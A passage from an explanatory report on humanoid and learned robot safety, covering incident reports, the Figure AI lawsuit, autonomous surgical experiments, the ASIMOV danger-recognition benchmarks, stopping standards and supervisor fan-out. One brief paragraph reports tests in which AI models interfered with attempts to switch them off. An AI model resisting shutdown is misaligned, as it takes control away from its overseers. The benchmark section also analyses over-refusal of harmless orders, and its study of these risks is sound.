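| Probable G1, Urumqi, June 2026 | Unknown, possibly an operator | Pain, no serious injury | Unmanaged spread |
| Shop robot, Saratov, September 2026 | Unknown, possibly an employee | None | Perhaps none |

None of these incidents shows signs that an outsider took control of the robot, although this is hard to rule out without the robots' logs. It is also hard to tell from a video whether a robot kept moving despite an attempt to stop it. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) reports that a dancing humanoid in a Shaanxi shopping mall hit a child in the face and continued its routine. It is not clear whether anybody tried to stop it.

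### The Figure AI lawsuit

Lawsuits can reveal internal test results and logs that videos don't show. Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

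Gruendel claims that impact tests on the Figure 02, the model that loaded sheet metal at BMW, produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). Gruendel also claims that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash in its stainless-steel door. Futurism quotes the complaint as saying the gash was a quarter of an inch deep, while Robotics and Automation News reports three-quarters of an inch.

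The force of a blow depends heavily on speed. In a simple model that treats the point of contact as a spring:

peak force = v × √(k × m)

Here v is the speed of the arm, m its effective mass and k the stiffness of the contact. Halving the speed halves the force, so if Gruendel's figure is right, the arm would have to move at less than half the test speed to stay below the fracture threshold. Many fenced factory arms can also kill a person, so the force alone does not show that Figure AI used the robot unsafely. The refrigerator incident, if it happened as Gruendel describes, is more worrying because a person was close by when the robot made a movement that nobody had commanded.

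Gruendel also claims that executives "gutted" a safety plan after he had presented it to prospective investors. If true, this would support the fear that robots are spreading without control, since the company would have cut back its precautions while rushing a product to market. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure AI replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and would disprove his allegations in court.

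In late November 2025, Gruendel had just sued for damages and requested a jury trial, and no court had tested his claims. Even a verdict might not settle how dangerous the robots are, because the central question is why Figure AI fired him. He could win by proving retaliation without proving every technical claim, or lose because the company had another reason to dismiss him.

### Lawsuits over delivery and factory robots

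A lawsuit over a wheeled delivery robot bears more directly on supervision. Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University, is suing Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its robots knocked her to the ground in 2023 (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026). She says it ran into her again while she was lying there. A police report obtained by 404 Media partly supports her account, describing how the robot began to drive away, then abruptly reversed and headed towards her again.

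Perez argues that an employee was supervising the robot remotely and failed to control it. Starship denies liability, and its lawyers argue that Perez contributed to the accident and already had some of her health problems, according to Kurir's *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene*. The first hearing is due in February 2027. If the court examines the remote supervision, the case could show whether the employee was inattentive or supervising in name only.

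Courts have dealt with factory robots for decades. In the early 1980s, a Michigan jury awarded $10 million over the death of a car-factory worker in an accident involving a malfunctioning robotic system, according to Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026). The case almost certainly concerned the 1979 death in which the robot's arm kept working after it struck the man.

In many American states, an injured person can win against a manufacturer by proving either a defect or an inadequate warning, without proving negligence. If a humanoid injured a customer, internal warnings like those Gruendel describes could therefore be important evidence that the maker knew of the risk. Legal 500 also reports that courts increasingly apply product liability to robots that companies run as a service, with remote monitoring and software updates.

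### "Attacks" and how often they happen

News outlets often use the word "attack" for events that involved no injury and no decision to hurt anyone. UNN's *Chinese Unitree robot attacked dancers during a performance in Beijing* describes a robot that flailed its limbs because of a malfunction and "nearly" hit dancers before the organisers cut its power. IBTimes UK's *Macau Police Detain Humanoid Robot After 'Harassing' 70-Year-Old Woman* is about a G1 that could not get past a woman on the pavement and stood still behind her, waiting. She was frightened enough to go to hospital.

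In December 2025 a G1 that was copying an engineer's movements kicked him, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). If the robot copied him correctly, it kicked because he did, and he was standing too close. Calling this an attack would draw attention to the robot's motives, when the practical question is how far away the person should stand.

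Incident databases can repeat such errors. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026) presents the Saratov video as an unexpected attack. Another AI-generated entry, OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), reports a settlement in the Xiangyang case, although 紫牛新闻 had reported six days earlier that there was no agreement. The parties may have settled that week, or the software may have mistaken a draft agreement that the family had refused to sign for a settlement. A count that treats database entries as confirmed robot attacks will include some events that did not happen as described.

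Videos also spread for reasons that have little to do with harm. The Saratov footage reached international media within days, while the far more serious Xiangyang accident drew wide attention only after nine months. Unitree robots appear in most of the cases, but Unitree is also one of the largest makers, so this does not show that its robots are more dangerous.

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a humanoid can injure a bystander. A rate again requires the hours that people spend near the robots, as well as the share of injuries reported:

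injury rate = reported injuries ÷ (share of injuries reported × hours near people)

Four of the six incidents in the table caused injuries. The videos are compatible with very different levels of risk, because we don't know how many hours humanoids spent performing near people over the same period or what share of injuries became public. Assuming a million hours, for example, the rate would be four injuries per million hours if every injury became public, and 80 if only one in 20 did.

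Single cases can still justify a precaution such as a physical barrier, which China Newsweek found was missing in the Xiangyang, Urumqi and Chengdu cases. A barrier that keeps children out of reach of a robot's leg prevents it from kicking them, whether an operator, a stored routine or a learned policy starts the movement. We can't calculate how many injuries barriers would prevent overall without data on shows that went well.

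## Laboratory experiments: what learned robots do without help and how they judge danger

Incident reports rarely show how long a robot had worked without trouble, and often do not show who was controlling it. Researchers in a laboratory know both, because they set the task, decide how much help to give and can count every attempt. However, they tend to choose easier conditions than a robot would meet in use, so the details of the set-up matter as much as the success rate. Some of the most closely documented experiments are in surgery.

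### How SRT-H operates

Researchers had automated parts of surgical operations before, mostly with pre-programmed movements. In Ars Technica's *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* (2025), the robotics researcher Ji Woong Kim compares those robots to arms that weld cars. STAR, a robot from Johns Hopkins University, operated on a live pig in 2022. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, it relied on hand-written planning rules, a special endoscope (the camera that surgeons insert into the body) and markers on the tissue.

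In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-written rules with two learned models that control a research version of the da Vinci. One model plans in words and the other moves the instruments.

Every three seconds, the planner receives the five latest endoscope images and outputs the next step (such as placing the second clip on the left tube), a yes or no on whether the robot needs to correct a mistake, and a correction (such as "move the left gripper closer to me"). If the answer is yes, the system passes the correction to the movement model. Otherwise, it passes on the next step. The movement model combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and from small cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.

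Splitting the work this way helps with long tasks. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* mentions another layered system, SurgicAI, which completed more than half of its multi-step tasks where single policies failed. Using words between the two layers also makes the robot easier to supervise, because a surgeon can read what it is about to do and correct it by speaking.

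Both models learned by imitating people. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consists of more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. They last about 20 hours in total, an average of about four seconds each. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, steered the robot. They often deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place so that the models could learn to recover.

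To use each organ many times, the assistants made a real cut only in the last repetition. In the earlier ones, they put the scissors around a tube without fully closing them, and the researchers later edited the recorded movements so that the blades closed.

### What eight successful operations prove

SRT-H performs the phase of a gallbladder removal that involves closing and cutting the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that supplies it. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on the first tube, cuts it, and does the same with the second. After each clip or cut, the instrument returns to its starting position. These returns make up eight of the 17 steps.

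The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight pig gallbladders. The organs were outside the body, and none had been used to train the robot.

Even eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%, because a robot with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of eight straight successes (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). To show that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need about 299 consecutive operations without a failure.

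The result is still impressive, because small risks add up over a long task. To have a 90% chance of getting through 17 steps, a robot must succeed at each one about 99.4% of the time. SRT-H made mistakes but recovered from them. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. In one video on the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the planner redirects it to one.

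*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the planner named the right next step 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but picked the right correction only 70% of the time. The planner chooses again every three seconds, so it can replace a bad instruction before it causes damage. This works when a gripper has missed its target, but it would not undo a cut through the wrong tube.

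Kim and colleagues write that the robot operated "fully autonomously without human intervention". This is accurate if an intervention means correcting the robot or taking over. But the robot paused for people to load new clips and change instruments, as a nurse would for a human surgeon. Judging by the sequence of steps, there were about seven such pauses per operation.

In the training experiments, people also dissected the tissue beforehand until both tubes were clearly visible, clamped the duct so that bile would not leak, and used another robot arm to hold the organ still. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. If Kim and colleagues selected the eight test organs in the same way, the success rate applies only to normal anatomy. A surgeon may not discover an unusual artery until the operation has begun.

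The organs also did not bleed or move with the animal's breathing. When the team added red dye to imitate blood, the robot still performed well. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H moved its instruments more smoothly but took about 41% longer. For this comparison, the researchers modified the instruments so that they did not clip or cut, and the surgeon and the robot could work on the same organs.

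Axel Krieger, who led the development of STAR and also worked on SRT-H, told Reuters that the advance leads to robots that "truly understand surgical procedures". Eight repetitions of one phase are weak evidence for that. New Atlas quotes him calling the work a "proof of concept", which describes the experiment better.

### A learned policy in live rabbits

Living tissue is a harder test. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to remove a rabbit's appendix. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four live rabbits. The policy then operated on four other rabbits, controlling two robot arms and their instruments, including one that cuts tissue with an electric current.

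The robot completed three of the four operations. In each of these, the policy controlled the robot for 15 to 34 seconds, in which it grasped and lifted the appendix, approached with the second instrument and cut. In the fourth rabbit, a joint limit stopped the robot during the handover, before the policy had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

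The researchers attribute the failure to the arm's controller, not the policy, but for the surgeon the result is the same because the robot did not do the job. One failure in four attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 75%, so the experiment shows that such an operation is possible but provides very little evidence of how reliable it is.

The robot was also less independent than SRT-H. The policy could carry out the movements, but it needed the surgeon to indicate, by pressing a key, which of four phases it was in. The surgeon also placed the instruments and could take back control at any moment. The researchers had built a model to recognise the phase automatically, but it matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. They attribute this to the endoscope, whose images differed from those in the training data.

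The policy was in control for only about 66 seconds in total. During that time, the instruments never strayed more than 0.84 millimetres from the point where they entered the body, well within the 5-millimetre limit at which the robot would stop. Every breach of that limit in the day's logs happened while a person was teleoperating the arms.

Before operating on live animals, Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulator, with 16 attempts each. Developers commonly check how closely a model's predicted movements match recorded ones. As the researchers retrained more of the image-recognition part, this match improved, but the share of attempts with a dangerous deviation at the entry point rose from 6% to 69%. A developer who relied only on this check would have picked one of the most dangerous designs.

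Replanning more often also made dangerous deviations more common. They occurred in 19% of attempts when the robot carried out three movements before generating a new plan, and in 69% when it replanned after every movement.

Other surgical tasks remain difficult even on dead tissue. In *ProCut* (2026), a robot cut chicken skin along a line a person had drawn on the endoscope image. A person also grasped the skin and pulled it tight by teleoperation. The robot tracked the cut, adjusted its path after each step, and succeeded half the time. Removing a tumour is harder because the robot has to cut through deep tissue whose boundary it cannot see from the surface. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) calls it a largely unexplored field.

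### A humanoid at the operating table

The humanoid that removed a gallbladder in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) had much less autonomy than SRT-H, though a headline about it can easily suggest more. A surgeon at the University of California San Diego steered every movement of the instruments from a console. The robot was a Unitree G1, a model that also dances at concerts, and a harness secured it in case it fell.

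The team used a humanoid robot to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. The robot's software kept each instrument pivoting around the small hole in the abdomen, which a da Vinci does mechanically. People applied the clips by hand because no clip applier fitted the robot, so the humanoid did only part of the phase that SRT-H automates. A second humanoid briefly held the camera and tissue in the first operation, but a human assistant did most of that work.

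| Measurement | First pig | Second pig |
|---|---|---|
| Active time at the console | 56 min 15 s | 31 min 59 s |
| Times the team positioned or recalibrated the robot | 8 | 4 |
| Pauses of more than three minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Complications | No major ones | Minor bile spillage and bleeding from the liver |

The second operation was much faster, perhaps because the surgeon had practised or because the animal was easier to operate on. The improvement may be slightly smaller than it looks, since the times for the four stages of the second operation add up to almost 35 minutes. The surgeon controlled the bleeding and spillage without abandoning the robot.

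The instruments responded about 0.156 seconds after the surgeon's hand moved, slightly longer than the 0.15 seconds that earlier studies consider desirable. At a speed of 5 centimetres a second, the instrument would be nearly 8 millimetres behind the hand. In bench tests, it strayed an average of 1.3 millimetres from a straight line but 10.4 millimetres from a circle 8 centimetres across. Surgical robots in clinical use are accurate to about 1 millimetre.

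In a standard exercise, 13 surgeons moved small objects between pegs. They took an average of 118 seconds with a da Vinci, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with hand-held instruments. They may have been slower with the hand-held instruments than with the humanoid partly because those instruments had unusual bending wrists and the surgeons had only about five minutes to practise with them.

Liang and colleagues do not consider the robot ready for patients. Four members of the surgical team rated its clinical readiness at 2.5 out of 5 on average and reported overheating and frequent repositioning. A hospital cannot put a humanoid's arms in a steriliser, so the researchers covered them with gloves, which would not be enough for an operation on a person.

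In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) had already used a teleoperated G1 to hold the endoscope during sinus surgery on a cadaver. They state that the operator did the thinking. Both experiments test whether a humanoid's body is steady and precise enough for the job. Separate tests would be needed for a policy that could do the job without a surgeon at the controls.

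Kernbach, Brat and colleagues (2026) write in *Humanoid robots in the operating room* that no meaningful studies yet show that humanoids make surgery safer or better. They propose that humanoids first pass laboratory tests and trials in a simulated operating room without patients. The robots would then start by cleaning and preparing the room, and only later hand over instruments. This order makes sense because mistakes in cleaning do less harm than mistakes in handling a scalpel.

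### General-purpose robots in unfamiliar surroundings

Household robots do a wider range of tasks than surgical robots, and every kitchen is different. Kernbach and colleagues cite work on general-purpose robots in settings such as homes and care, where performance rose from 32% to 71% at placing objects and from 57% to 78% at sorting them. Training on data from several kinds of robot raised success rates by up to about 50%. Even after these large improvements, the robots failed at more than one task in five, so they still need somebody nearby.

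Kernbach and colleagues do not give the number of interventions, but we can estimate it roughly. If a home robot did 30 sorting jobs a day, succeeded at 78% of them and needed help with every failure, its owner would have to step in six or seven times a day. The number could be much lower if the robot noticed its failures and tried again, as SRT-H does.

Success rates also depend on how researchers score a task. Some count the share of objects that end up in the right place, while others count only complete successes. A robot that puts away seven of ten dishes scores 70% on the first measure and zero on the second. If a robot has a 71% chance of placing each object correctly, and the chances are independent, it will place five in a row correctly only 18% of the time. A robot that scores well on short tasks can therefore still fail often over an afternoon of housework.

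Vision-language-action models may not transfer well to a new kind of work. In their simulator, Yee and colleagues also tested GR00T-H, a model of this type for medical robots, after further training on their own rabbit data. It lifted the tissue in half of its 16 attempts but never closed the second instrument on it. The best design, a smaller policy built for the task, closed the second instrument on the tissue in 81% of its attempts. The comparison somewhat favors the smaller policy, because it received the current phase of the task as input and GR00T-H did not.

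Small changes in surroundings can matter more than the difficulty of the task. When Yee and colleagues moved their phase-recognition model from recorded video to a real robot with a rabbit cadaver, the model typically jumped to the final phase within 11 seconds and stayed there. Some learned robots do tolerate some changes, as SRT-H tolerated red dye. Without testing, it is hard to predict which changes a model will tolerate.

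Factories are easier than unfamiliar rooms in this respect. The parts, lighting and floor stay much the same, and engineers can collect training data at the station where the robot will work. But in a factory the robot must repeat its task thousands of times. A 1% failure rate would hardly show up in a laboratory test of 50 attempts, but at 261 attempts an hour, the rate of Amazon's stowing robot, it would mean more than two failures an hour.

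In homes, a robot repeats each task less often, but its surroundings change constantly, with toys on the floor, pets underfoot and visitors who have never seen the robot before. Researchers usually put the objects back between attempts and end the test when something goes wrong, whereas a robot at home has to continue from whatever mess it has made. Endurance tests like Figure AI's livestream of humanoids sorting packages don't show whether a robot could cope with these conditions, because the robots did one task in one place.

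### Recognising danger

A robot can be good at moving objects and still fail to detect the danger of putting bleach next to a baby's milk. Researchers usually test this kind of judgement with questions, images or simulated tasks, because a real test could harm a child.

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tests the language models that interpret a robot's instructions and choose its actions. The researchers had the models make decisions a robot might face around people, such as how close to stand, which facial expression to show, and how to assist in a rescue or at home. They checked whether the models treated people differently based on their identity and whether they accepted unsafe requests. They concluded that robots run by such models could discriminate, act violently, or break the law.

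Discrimination can also be a safety problem. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. If a rescue robot made the same mistake, it might leave someone behind. The language models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not show how often current models make such choices.

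Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models recognise physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, which included questions based on hospital injury reports. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini gave the desired answer to about 90% of the injury questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% on the whole benchmark.

The researchers also gave the models a "constitution", a list of rules to follow. GPT-4 Turbo scored 92% on the injury questions with science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and between 90% and 93% with three sets of rules written by Gemini. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached almost 95% with one of the Gemini-written sets. A good list of rules helps a little, but even the best-scoring model got about one question in 20 wrong.

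The effect of a 10% error rate depends on how common dangerous orders are. Suppose a robot receives 10,000 orders, of which 100 are dangerous, and its model misjudges 10% of each kind. It will carry out ten dangerous orders and refuse 990 harmless ones, or 11 for every dangerous order it correctly refuses. The people around it may then get used to overriding its refusals, including the correct ones.

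The newer version, ASIMOV-2.0, covers more rare accidents and adds videos and physical limits. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind generated the videos with AI, which makes it possible to show an accident without staging one. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, summarises the three weaknesses that the benchmark revealed:

- Models understand danger better in text than in video, although a working robot mostly has to rely on its cameras.
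- No model reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use or how far it can reach.
- Smaller models that can run on the robot itself score lower than large ones in a data centre.

The last weakness forces developers to make a trade-off. A large model may judge a situation better, but the robot has to wait for its answer and needs a network connection. If a toddler runs towards a robot that is carrying hot soup, a slightly worse judgement that arrives in time is more useful than a better one that arrives too late.

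A model could also recognise a danger but fail to act on it, for example by correctly answering that hot soup burns and still handing the bowl to a toddler when told to. In July 2026 Google DeepMind therefore added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for help when uncertain. A test of refusals alone would favour a robot that refuses everything. Yee and colleagues had the same problem in their simulator, where a policy that did nothing never broke a safety limit, so they counted only attempts in which the robot also made progress.

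*ARC* points out that the benchmark tests a model, while the owner of a warehouse or hospital needs to know what a particular robot may do at that site. Even a perfect score would not answer that question. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes how Google DeepMind supplements the model's judgement with separate, lower-level collision-avoidance systems, which can stop an arm even if the model has misjudged the situation.

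### Possible failures and frequent ones

Security researchers have also shown in experiments that outsiders can take control of some commercial robots. In other tests, AI models have sometimes interfered when people tried to switch them off.

A takeover that works on one robot may work on thousands of others that run the same software. But security researchers deliberately look for weaknesses, and often have more time and skill than a typical intruder. Researchers who test whether models resist shutdown also design situations that give a model a reason to resist. The share of tests that end badly is therefore a poor estimate of how often the same thing happens in a warehouse.

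For unsafe choices, a simple calculation shows which part a laboratory can supply:

injuries per year = dangerous situations per year × chance of an unsafe choice × chance that nothing prevents the injury

A benchmark such as ASIMOV estimates the chance of an unsafe choice. Suppose this is 10%, and that separate safety systems and supervisors prevent 99% of the resulting injuries. A thousand dangerous situations a year would then lead to one injury, and a million would lead to a thousand. The test score would be the same in both cases, and only records from robots in use can show roughly how many dangerous situations actually occur. The number of injuries depends just as much on the assumed 99%. If only 90% were prevented, there would be ten times as many.

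## Stopping and supervising a robot: the engineering and the rules

When a robot makes an unsafe choice, a safety function or a supervisor may still prevent an injury. Before the robot starts work, engineers can calculate much about the safety function, such as how much distance the robot needs and how often its stop may fail. It is much harder to calculate how well a supervisor will perform.

### Three ways to stop

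Machine builders distinguish three stop categories, which come from an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

| Category | What happens to the power | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once | Emergency stop on a simple machine |
| 1 | It stays on while the motors brake, then goes off | Stopping a heavy arm without letting it swing or sag |
| 2 | It stays on after the stop | Holding an arm still while a worker loads a part |

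A Category 0 stop is the simplest because it needs only a switch that cuts power to the motors. The motors then can't brake, so a moving arm coasts until friction or mechanical brakes stop it. A Category 2 stop saves time when the robot will soon continue, but a fault could set the arm moving again, so a separate device has to check that the arm stays still.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, makes similar distinctions. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to its motors or, if it has to keep the energy on for operational reasons, monitor that it stays stopped. An emergency stop must act "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", and it may back up other safeguards but not replace them.

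That last rule exists because an emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time. A light curtain, a row of invisible beams across an opening, stops the robot when a person breaks a beam, even if nobody is paying attention.

### Why safety functions are separate from AI

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) divide a safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction. They work for Siemens and use one of the company's emergency stops as an example. When somebody presses the button, a safety controller evaluates the signal and two contactors (heavy-duty switches) cut the power. If one contactor sticks, the other still cuts the power.

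These components work regardless of why the robot is moving. If a learned policy misidentifies a worker's sleeve as a workpiece and moves the robot toward it, the contactors will still cut the power.

Engineers also keep AI out of the safety function because it is very hard to prove how rarely a learned policy fails. To show with 95% confidence that a device fails less than once in a million hours, they would have to run it for about three million hours without a failure. A thousand robots running 4,000 hours a year would need nine months to reach that total, and retraining the policy could invalidate the result. Engineers can calculate a contactor's failure rate from the number of times it can switch before it wears out.

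Most safety functions protect people only from the robot's movements, so they would not stop a care robot from giving a patient someone else's pills.

### How far away a person must be

Some robots work without a fence and stop when a person comes too close. This is called speed and separation monitoring. The robot has to start stopping when the distance falls to:

S = v₁ × (t₁ + t₂) + v₂ × t₁ + B + C

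Here v₁ is the person's speed towards the arm, and v₂ is the arm's speed towards the person. The system takes t₁ to react, and the arm then takes t₂ to stop, travelling a distance B as it brakes. C is a margin for measurement errors and for a hand that reaches forward before the sensors detect it.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards an arm moving at 1 metre a second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm stops 0.3 seconds later. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and, if it slows down evenly, another 0.15 metres while braking. The total is 0.89 metres, or about 1.1 metres with a 20-centimetre margin.

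Most of this distance comes from the person's movement, so halving the arm's speed saves only about 12 centimetres unless the arm also stops sooner. Slow reactions matter more, because each extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres. If the robot relied on a learned policy to detect people, and that policy finished a one-second run of commands before processing a new image, the delay could add up to 2.6 metres.

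The international standard for positioning safeguards assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second and that a hand reaches at 2 metres a second. A child running towards a dancing robot may move faster than either.

### How hard a robot may hit

When a robot must work so close to people that contact is likely, engineers limit the force of the contact, a method called power and force limiting. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists it as one of three types of collaboration in the current standard for industrial robots, along with separation monitoring and hand-guided control, in which a person leads the robot by hand.

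The force limits depend on the part of the body, because a blow that a thigh can tolerate might injure a face. The limits are lower for pinching than for a brief blow, because a person trapped between a robot arm and a table can't move away. There are also limits on pressure, because the tip of a screwdriver does more damage than a rounded joint pushing with the same force.

Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit. In the simple spring model of a collision, the peak force is v × √(k × m), so the highest permitted speed is:

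v = F ÷ √(k × m)

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the contact and m is the effective mass. For example, with a limit of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 8 kilograms, the arm could move at up to 0.63 metres a second. Four times the mass would halve that speed, which is why robots designed for contact tend to be light and fairly slow.

The calculation has to include the tool and whatever the robot is carrying, because a padded arm that meets every limit when it carries nothing can still injure somebody when it is holding a knife.

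### How rarely a safety function may fail

Safety functions can fail too, for example when a sensor no longer detects people or a contactor's metal surfaces weld together. Engineers rate these functions by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour, on a scale of performance levels from a to e, where e is the strictest. Industrial robots usually require level d, which corresponds to a probability between one in ten million and one in a million per hour.

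If each of the world's five million industrial robots runs 4,000 hours a year, together they run 20 billion hours. Even at such low rates, one level d safety function per robot would mean 2,000 to 20,000 dangerous failures a year.

The higher number is an upper bound on the random failures that level d allows, not a count of injuries. Many safety functions are much more reliable than required. The Siemens emergency stop has a calculated failure rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would mean about 147 failures a year across all five million robots. A failure injures someone only if a person relies on the safety function before anyone discovers the fault, and the robot then hits that person. For example, a broken light curtain harms nobody if a technician repairs it before anyone enters the cell.

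However, the rate leaves out some of the ways people get hurt, such as when a light curtain is mounted too close to the robot, when workers remove a guard because it slows them down, or when a technician goes inside the fence without switching the robot off. Most of the deaths in Layne's study happened during maintenance.

### Why a humanoid breaks the scheme

When the power is cut, a factory arm with brakes is harmless, but a humanoid standing on two legs falls over. The fall releases energy equal to mass × gravity × height. If a 30-kilogram robot's centre of gravity drops by 0.6 metres, this is 30 × 9.81 × 0.6, or about 177 joules. The arm, with an effective mass of 8 kilograms, has only 4 joules of kinetic energy when it moves at 1 metre a second. A person under a falling humanoid would not absorb all 177 joules, but even a small part could injure them, and falling humanoids have already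 hurt people.

Ding and colleagues call this problem the "fail-passive gap", because ordinary machines become safe passively, without power or computation. To find out how much of the usual engineering still works, they built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell in which a Unitree G1 picked up and put down a one-inch cube. A conveyor blocked most of the way in, and a light curtain covered the open side. Certified components detected intrusions, evaluated them and sent the stop signal by radio. The signal was a command to come to a standstill and keep balancing, with the power left on.

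The equipment outside the robot took 0.06 to 0.1 seconds. The robot then took 0.3 to 1 second to stop, and Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the cell's shorter side. The safe distance is greater if the robot is also walking towards the person.

The worst case may be slightly longer than 1.1 seconds. That figure appears to include the radio link's usual delay of up to 39 milliseconds, but the system waits up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost. With the longer delay, the total is almost 1.3 seconds and the person covers about 2 metres.

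Making the robot stop faster could make it less safe, because it may topple if it brakes too hard. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down in a suitable place before it can stand still.

The researchers also interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but 12 stops are too few to show that failures are as rare as one in a million hours. The G1's onboard computer is an ordinary commercial one with no safety rating, and nobody has established how often its balance policy fails. That policy is now part of the safety function, so engineers can no longer keep the two separate.

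Even the stop category is unclear. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the stop to Category 1, but Category 2 seems closer if the motors stay on while the robot stands there. A robot that crouched or sat down before switching itself off would fit Category 1 better and have less far to fall, but this would take extra time.

For now, the most dependable solution is to keep people out of the robot's reach. The barrier around Digit at Schaeffler's factory protects people whether the robot stops, falls or keeps walking on the spot, as long as the barrier is strong enough and far enough away.

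### Predicting whether a stop will work

A humanoid may be able to stop safely while walking but not while leaning over a conveyor. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a program to tell when a stop is safe. They recorded a G1 humanoid taking an object from a conveyor cart and carrying it away, recreated moments from the recordings in a simulator and triggered a stop in each. A stop failed if the robot fell or hit something. In most failures, the legs stayed still but the upper body hit something, because the stopping policy raised the arms regardless of the surroundings.

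In five new recordings of the real robot, the program recognised 94.1% of the moments when a stop would have failed. It also gave a false alarm at 30% of the moments when a stop would have worked. The correct answers apparently came from the simulator here too, so the test doesn't show how often the real robot would have fallen.

Sun and colleagues argue that their program could meet the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial rating roughly equivalent to performance level d. In simulation, they could adjust it to recognise more than 99% of the dangerous moments, though it then gave false alarms at 38% of the harmless ones. The argument is weak, because the rating depends on how often the entire safety function fails, including the hardware, and the result for the real robot was below 99%. When the researchers increased the floor's friction in the simulator, the program recognised only 74.7%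 of the dangerous moments.

Three of the Siemens engineers worked on both studies. In the later one, they and their colleagues conclude that such a program can reduce the risk but can't by itself provide the evidence needed for certification. It may still be worth having, because it could make a robot that can't stop safely over the conveyor move more slowly there, or avoid leaning over it when someone is near.

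### How many robots one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage the fan-out. A common estimate is:

fan-out = unattended time ÷ intervention time + 1

The unattended time is how long a robot works before it needs help, and the intervention time is how long the person needs to help it. While one robot works unattended, the person can help others, and the "+ 1" counts that first robot.

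If each robot works for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, one person can supervise an estimated 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 robots. With perfect timing, five would always be working while the person helped the sixth.

Faults rarely happen at such convenient times. If the working and intervention times vary randomly around the same averages, each following an exponential distribution, then by standard queueing formulas at least one of the six robots would be waiting for help 58% of the time. The average wait would be nearly three minutes, and only about four robots would be working at any moment.

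The supervisor also has to notice that a robot needs help and work out what went wrong. If this adds a minute to each intervention, the estimate falls from six robots to about four (10 ÷ 3 + 1 ≈ 4.3). A supervisor with 20 robots would need each to run for 57 minutes at a time without help, even with perfect timing.

Companies could easily calculate these estimates from their own records, but they seldom publish them. Without the number and length of the interventions at BMW, for example, nobody outside the companies can tell whether one technician could have looked after two Figure robots or 50.

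### Fading attention

People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

Reliable automation can make people less attentive too. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers did several flight-simulator tasks at once while an automatic system watched for engine faults. When the system was consistently reliable, people noticed far fewer of its failures than when its reliability varied. They did much better when watching the system was their only task.

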